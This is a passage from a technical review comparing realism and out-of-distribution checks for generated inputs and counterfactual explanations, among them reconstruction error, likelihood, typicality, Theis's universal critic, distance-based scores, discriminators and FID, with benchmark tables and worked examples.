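An example in three dimensions, adapted from theirs, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model places 99.9% of its probability on a flat, disc-like cloud with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.0001, and the other 0.1% on a needle-like cloud with standard deviations of 1, 0.0001 and 0.0001. The density at the centre of the needle is ten times that at the centre of the disc, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle.

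The local dimension is the number of directions in which an input can vary freely, which is two for the disc and one for the needle. Kamkari and colleagues accept an input as real only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high enough. To estimate the dimension with a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the input several times and collect the density gradients at the noisy copies. Close to the data, these gradients point back towards the surface on which the data lie, so they cover the directions that lead off the surface. The dimension is the number of remaining directions, which run along the surface. A denoising autoencoder's $r(x) - x$ approximates the same gradient, so in principle it could be used to estimate the dimension too.

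### A direct comparison with reconstruction error

Kamkari and colleagues compared these checks on eight pairs of datasets. For the reconstruction method, they tested the full version by Graham and colleagues, which uses many noise levels and LPIPS. The table gives the AUROC for four of the pairs. The averages over all eight are calculated from the published results.

| Check | Clothing → digits | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | Average of 8 |
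|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: likelihood | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.549 |
| Flow: complexity correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.799 |
| Flow: likelihood and dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.906 |
| Diffusion: likelihood | 0.240 | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 | 0.701 |
| Diffusion: length of density gradient | 0.075 | 0.883 | 0.716 | 0.120 | 0.358 |
| Diffusion: reconstruction | 0.970 | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
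| Diffusion: likelihood and dimension | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 | 0.931 |
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.948 | 0.961 |

Reconstruction easily beats plain likelihood here and ties with the combination of likelihood and dimension. The combination needs no outside knowledge, whereas LPIPS relies on a classifier trained on other photographs. But the test also gives the combination an advantage, because its AUROC assumes the best pair of values for its two thresholds at every false-alarm rate. Finding that pair requires labelled foreign images.

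The density gradient row is the most relevant to the direct error. An ideal denoising autoencoder's direct error is proportional to the squared length of this gradient, so at very low noise the two would rank images in the same order. This follows from the formula in the theory section; Kamkari and colleagues do not claim it. This ranking is nearly right on some pairs and nearly backwards on others, so reversing the score would only change which pairs fail. The same diffusion model averages 0.931 when it reconstructs from many noise levels, so how the error is computed matters more than whether the check uses reconstruction or likelihood.

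The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues, which also uses reconstruction error as its score, has the best average. Kamkari and colleagues point out that it generates poorer images, but this matters little to someone who only wants a score.

The complexity correction shows that tuning a check to known failures can make it worse on other cases. It fixes the flow's results on three of the four pairs where likelihood does worse than chance, but lowers the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771 on SVHN against CIFAR-10, where likelihood already worked. Kamkari and colleagues also tried the corrected ratio from *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, and it was above chance on only three of the eight pairs. They had to adapt it to a different kind of diffusion model, which may partly explain why it did worse than in the original paper.

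### Typicality

Even a perfect density model can give its highest likelihood to an input that looks nothing like the data. For example, a 784-dimensional standard Gaussian has its highest density at the origin, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ units away, because a sample's squared length is a sum of 784 terms that average 1. The log density at that distance is about 784/2, or 392, lower than at the origin. If the 784 numbers were pixels and zero meant mid-grey, the most probable image would be a plain grey square, while samples would look like static.

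The direct error shares this failure. For this distribution, the ideal denoiser shrinks every input towards the origin, and its direct error is

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\right)^2 \|x\|^2,$$

which is zero for the grey square. The corrupt-and-restore error is not zero there, but it is still lower than anywhere else.

Something similar happens in real image models. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) introduced a way to generate images with much higher likelihood than those a diffusion model normally produces. Depending on the noise level, the results were often cartoon-like drawings or blurry images, even when the training data contained no such images. An ideal denoiser's direct error is zero at any peak of the smoothed density, so a counterfactual search that lowers reconstruction error could end at one of these images.

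Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed to test whether an input's likelihood is about as high as that of real data, instead of as high as possible. An input is typical if

$$\left| -\log p(x) - H \right|$$

is small, where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over real data. The grey square fails this test because its log density is 392 too high.

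Serrà and colleagues tried a version of this test on single images, using a flow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.845 on house numbers but fell from 0.621 to 0.458 on the celebrity faces in CelebA. The faces had slightly lower likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs, so treating high likelihoods as suspicious made the test less accurate. The complexity correction did better on both, at 0.950 and 0.863. Serrà and colleagues also list published results for the original test with two images at a time, which were much worse (0.420 on house numbers). The benefit of typicality therefore seems to depend on the details of the model and the test.

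By the same idea, a reconstruction error far above or below the average for real data could be suspicious. The standard GAN's very low error on COMPAS, in the comparison by Nemirovsky and colleagues, would then be a warning instead of a success.

However, an input can be typical without being realistic. In the Gaussian example, an image in which every pixel equals 1 has a length of exactly 28. It has the same likelihood and direct error as an ordinary sample, even though it is a flat square and such samples look like static.

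### Theis's argument

Theis (2024) argues in *What makes an image realistic?* that neither probability nor typicality can define realism. His example is a program that simulates tosses of a coin with a very slight bias towards heads. The most probable sequence is all heads, but anyone who saw the program print it would suspect a bug. If the coin is fair, every sequence has the same probability, so all heads is also perfectly typical.

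Another problem with density is that it depends on how the data are recorded. For an exponential distribution with rate 1, values near zero have the highest density, but if the same data are recorded as $y = e^{-x}$, all values have equal density. Reconstruction error similarly depends on how the features are scaled.

According to Theis, probability and typicality both answer the wrong question. They describe how an input would behave if it came from the distribution $P$, whereas a judge of realism wants to know whether it did. That depends on how well other explanations account for the input. He proposes the score

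$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x),$$

where $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. He calls $U$ a universal critic.

Every sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has the same probability, so the first term is always 1,000 bits. A short program can print 1,000 heads, so $K$ might be 50 and the score 950, and the critic rejects that sequence. An ordinary random sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its score is close to zero.

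The critic can also score several inputs together, so it can detect a generator that repeats itself. Suppose a generator always produces the same convincing digit, which has a code length of 500 bits under $P$ and also takes 500 bits for a program to describe, so a single copy scores about zero. Ten thousand copies have a total code length of 5,000,000 bits under $P$, but a program can describe the digit once and repeat it, so the batch scores nearly 5,000,000. An average of single-image errors would not reveal the repetition.

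The main objection is that no program can compute $K$. Theis accepts this and offers the critic as a standard for judging practical methods. He regards the complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues as a rough version of the critic that uses a compressor instead of the shortest program, and he takes its success as support for his definition. The results with JPEG2000 show how much can be lost by using a compressor. If the compressor misses a simple pattern in an unrealistic input, it will overestimate the input's complexity and the score will be too low.

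Another objection is that the critic is stricter than human judgement, because it would eventually detect any pattern that a program can describe, including ones no viewer would notice. Theis intends this, as his definition concerns an ideal observer. He suggests modelling human limits by restricting the explanations available to the critic. For counterfactuals, the stricter standard is suitable if realism means fit to the data distribution, but not if it means plausibility to a viewer.

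Kamkari and colleagues suggest that the high likelihood of house numbers comes from an error in the model, not a flaw in density as a measure. They think it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, in which case the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs would be near zero at a house number. This may be right for house numbers, but it doesn't explain the coin and Gaussian examples, where the density is known exactly and is still higher for the wrong input. The normalised autoencoder's strong results suggest that a better density model can remove many of the practical failures, even if density is the wrong definition in principle.

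*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) applies a related standard to data compression, requiring a restored sequence to pass every test that a program could carry out. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, one such test checks whether the longest run of heads is close to $\log_2 1000$, or about 10. The paper proves that a compression scheme can meet this standard with essentially no penalty. The standard is therefore a reasonable goal for designing a generator, but it does not provide a usable score, because the critic that combines all the tests cannot be computed.

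### Distance to real examples

A simpler check needs no model at all. It measures how far the generated input lies from real examples. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, define the implausibility of a counterfactual $x'$ as its average distance from a sample $X$ of real training examples of the new class:

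$$\mathrm{impl}(x') = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{dist}(x', x).$$

An earlier version used only the nearest example, but that example might be an outlier, so Altmeyer and colleagues take an average. Both versions use only examples from the new class, so they can penalise a counterfactual that still looks like its old class, which the error of a single autoencoder can't do.

Averaging distances gives better scores to inputs in the middle of the class. In the 784-dimensional Gaussian, two random samples are about 39.6 units apart, but the origin is only about 28 units from each of them, so the grey square at the origin looks more plausible than any real sample. The nearest-neighbour version has the same bias here. With 10,000 training examples, the nearest one is about 25 units from the origin and about 36 from a typical new sample. Real images vary in fewer directions, which should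 make the bias smaller, but a blurry average digit could still score well.

The result also depends on the choice of distance measure. Suppose an image contains a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the line one pixel to the side changes 40 pixels, a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{40}$, or 6.3. Erasing the line changes 20 pixels, a distance of 4.5. By this measure, a blank image is closer to the original than an image with the line moved one pixel. Altmeyer and colleagues use Euclidean distance for tables and structural dissimilarity, which compares local patterns, for images. They acknowledge that choosing a distance case by case is a limitation.

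Their MNIST results suggest that the choice did not fully solve the problem. In one experiment, a method that searches the codes of a variational autoencoder and the method of Schut and colleagues had nearly the same implausibility (0.301 and 0.303). In their example for the same kind of classifier, the first method turns a 9 into a fairly convincing 7, while the second produces something that they compare to an adversarial example. They also report that one version of their own method produced much better images than the variational autoencoder, although its implausibility was slightly higher (0.306). They were judging their own method, but their judgement disagrees with their own metric.

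The same distance from real examples can be normal in one part of a dataset and unusual in another. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing how closely real examples surround the input with how closely they surround its neighbours. A value near 1 means the input is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a larger value means it is more isolated. For example, an input one unit from a cluster gets a high value if the cluster's members are 0.1 apart, but not if they are ten apart. The result still depends on the distance measure and the number of neighbours chosen.

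An isolation forest builds each tree by repeatedly picking a random feature and splitting the real examples at a random value of that feature. Unusual inputs tend to end up alone after few splits, so the score is based on the average number of splits over many trees. The method uses no distances, so it makes no difference whether income is in dollars or thousands of dollars.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for counterfactuals. Each split uses only one feature, so an odd combination of ordinary values, such as many bedrooms in a small house, can be hard to isolate. The score also stops changing as an input moves further beyond the edge of the real data. In the earlier example with data between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the point (100, 100) follows the same path through every tree as the largest real example, so the two get the same score. That is better than PCA's error of zero, but the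 local outlier factor would identify the distant point much more clearly.

### Discriminators

Another approach is to train a classifier, or discriminator, on real and generated inputs. If it can't tell them apart, the generator is realistic as far as the classifier can determine. The best possible discriminator for a generator with density $q$ uses the ratio

$$\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

which is high where the generator produces an input more often than the data do. It can therefore detect the grey square in the Gaussian example. A generator that keeps producing that square has a high $q$ there, and the ratio is large even though $p$ is at its peak.

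A discriminator needs many examples from the generator, so it can't judge an isolated input from an unknown source. Every new generator needs a new discriminator, and scores from differently trained discriminators are hard to compare. Theis adds that when a generator trains against a discriminator, the discriminator's dependence on the generator's distribution $q$ makes training unstable. He designed the universal critic to avoid this by not depending on the generator.

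A discriminator may also learn differences unrelated to realism, as the detectors that learned to recognise JPEG compression did. MNIST backgrounds are always exactly black, so a discriminator could reject every image from a counterfactual method that leaves background pixel values of 0.001.

Hvilshøj and colleagues propose the Label Variation Score, a milder use of extra classifiers for data with several labels per image. They train a separate classifier for each label and measure how much its prediction changes between the original and the counterfactual. Adding makeup to a face should change the prediction for "wearing lipstick" but not the one for "smiling". They found that the score agreed well with human interpretation on two datasets. It can reveal unwanted changes only in labelled attributes.

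### Scores in a pretrained feature space

Distances between pixels are a poor guide to similarity, so many checks first pass images through a classifier trained on a large collection of photographs and compare its internal activations, called features. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) uses features to define a realism score for single images. Around each real image, it draws a sphere that reaches to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. For a generated image with features $\phi$, the score is

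$$R(\phi) = \max_i \frac{\rho_i}{\|\phi - \phi_i\|},$$

where $\phi_i$ are the features of real image $i$ and $\rho_i$ is the radius of its sphere. A score of at least 1 means that the generated image lies inside at least one sphere.

For example, a generated image one unit from a real image whose sphere has a radius of 2 scores at least 2. But spheres are large where real images are sparse, and a generated image ten units from a real image whose sphere has a radius of 20 also scores at least 2. The paper warns that such cases can produce wildly inaccurate scores, so it leaves out the largest spheres. This makes the scores more consistent, but it removes the spheres of rare real images, so a realistic generated image near one of them may score badly.

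In the paper's test on BigGAN images, high-scoring images generally showed a clear object of the right class, while the objects in low-scoring images were often distorted beyond recognition. This test covers only the extremes, so it doesn't show whether the score can rank two images of similar quality, which is the usual task with counterfactuals.

*Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023) describes a companion measure, the rarity score, which is the radius of the smallest sphere that contains the generated image. A high score means the image is in a sparse region. Together, the two scores can distinguish an unusual but realistic image from an ordinary one, which reconstruction error cannot do.

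All of these scores depend on what the classifier's features represent. Features learned from photographs may fail to capture differences that matter in X-rays, and they can't be computed for a table of loan applicants.

The most widely used measure of this kind, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares two sets of images. It computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features for each set, then

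$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}.$$

A lower FID means the sets are more alike. FID cannot sensibly grade a single image because one image has no spread. Suppose there are 256 independent features, each with a variance of 1 over the real data. A set with the same mean and covariance as the real data has an FID of zero. A single real image, treated as a set with $\Sigma = 0$, has an FID of about 512 on average. An image whose features all equal the mean has an FID of 256, so a bland average would again score better than every typical real image.

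FID can be misleading for sets too. It uses only means and covariances, so two sets can have an FID of zero while their features are distributed quite differently. For counterfactuals, Hvilshøj and colleagues note that FID doesn't account for which original each image came from. A good generator could score well by returning realistic images unrelated to the inputs. They also found that methods making tiny, adversarial changes can get good scores. A method that changes nothing has an FID of exactly zero against the test images.

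### Whether the checks agree

Different checks sometimes rank a generator's images the same way. *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2024) ranked 2,000 generated images by the density of their codes in the generator's own code space. For both generators tested, StyleGAN2 and a latent diffusion model, the images with the highest code density also had the highest average realism scores. Because these scores are averaged over many images, the two measures may still rank individual images very differently.

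The checks agree less reliably on which generator is best. In the audit by Hvilshøj and colleagues, IM1, IM2 and the oracle score agreed on the best method for MNIST but not for celebrity photographs. Uncertainty and implausibility also disagreed when Altmeyer and colleagues used Californian housing data to test the method of Schut and colleagues, which is designed to produce realistic inputs by reducing the classifier's uncertainty. With one group of classifiers, the method had lower uncertainty than plain gradient descent (0.10 against 0.16), but its implausibility was no better (1.15 against 1.13). With another group, its uncertainty was again lower, but its implausibility was worse (1.10 against 0.99).

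The most useful check to combine with reconstruction error is one that has a different weakness. Likelihood is a poor choice because it also favours simple images. A discriminator is a better choice because it can detect when a generator keeps producing the same simple image.

| Check | Quantity measured | Single inputs or sets | Main failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reconstruction error | Distance from input to reconstruction | Single | Low for simple inputs and tiny changes | One autoencoder, one pass per input |
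| Likelihood | Estimated density | Single | High for simple foreign inputs | One density model; one pass with a flow |
| Complexity-corrected likelihood | Bits under the model minus compressed size | Single | Depends on the compressor; weak on near misses | Density model and a compressor |
| Likelihood and local dimension | Density and number of free directions | Single | Needs two well-chosen thresholds | Density model and many gradients per input |
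| Typicality | Gap between an input's likelihood and the average for real data | Single or small sets | Accepts unrealistic inputs with ordinary likelihood | About the same as likelihood |
| Universal critic | Bits under the distribution minus shortest description | Both | Impossible to compute | None practical |
| Implausibility | Average distance to real examples | Single | Favours average-looking inputs; depends on the distance | No training; many distances per input |
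| Local outlier factor | Isolation compared with neighbours | Single | Depends on the distance and number of neighbours | Neighbour search |
| Isolation forest | Random splits needed to isolate an input | Single | Misses odd combinations; no distinction beyond the data's edge | Low |
| Discriminator | How much likelier an input is to be generated than real | Single, after training on a set | Learns irrelevant differences | New classifier for each generator |
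| Realism score | Closeness to real images in feature space | Single | Depends on the features; unreliable where data are sparse | Pretrained classifier and neighbour search |
| FID | Difference in feature means and covariances | Sets | Rewards unchanged inputs; ignores individual images | Pretrained classifier and many images |
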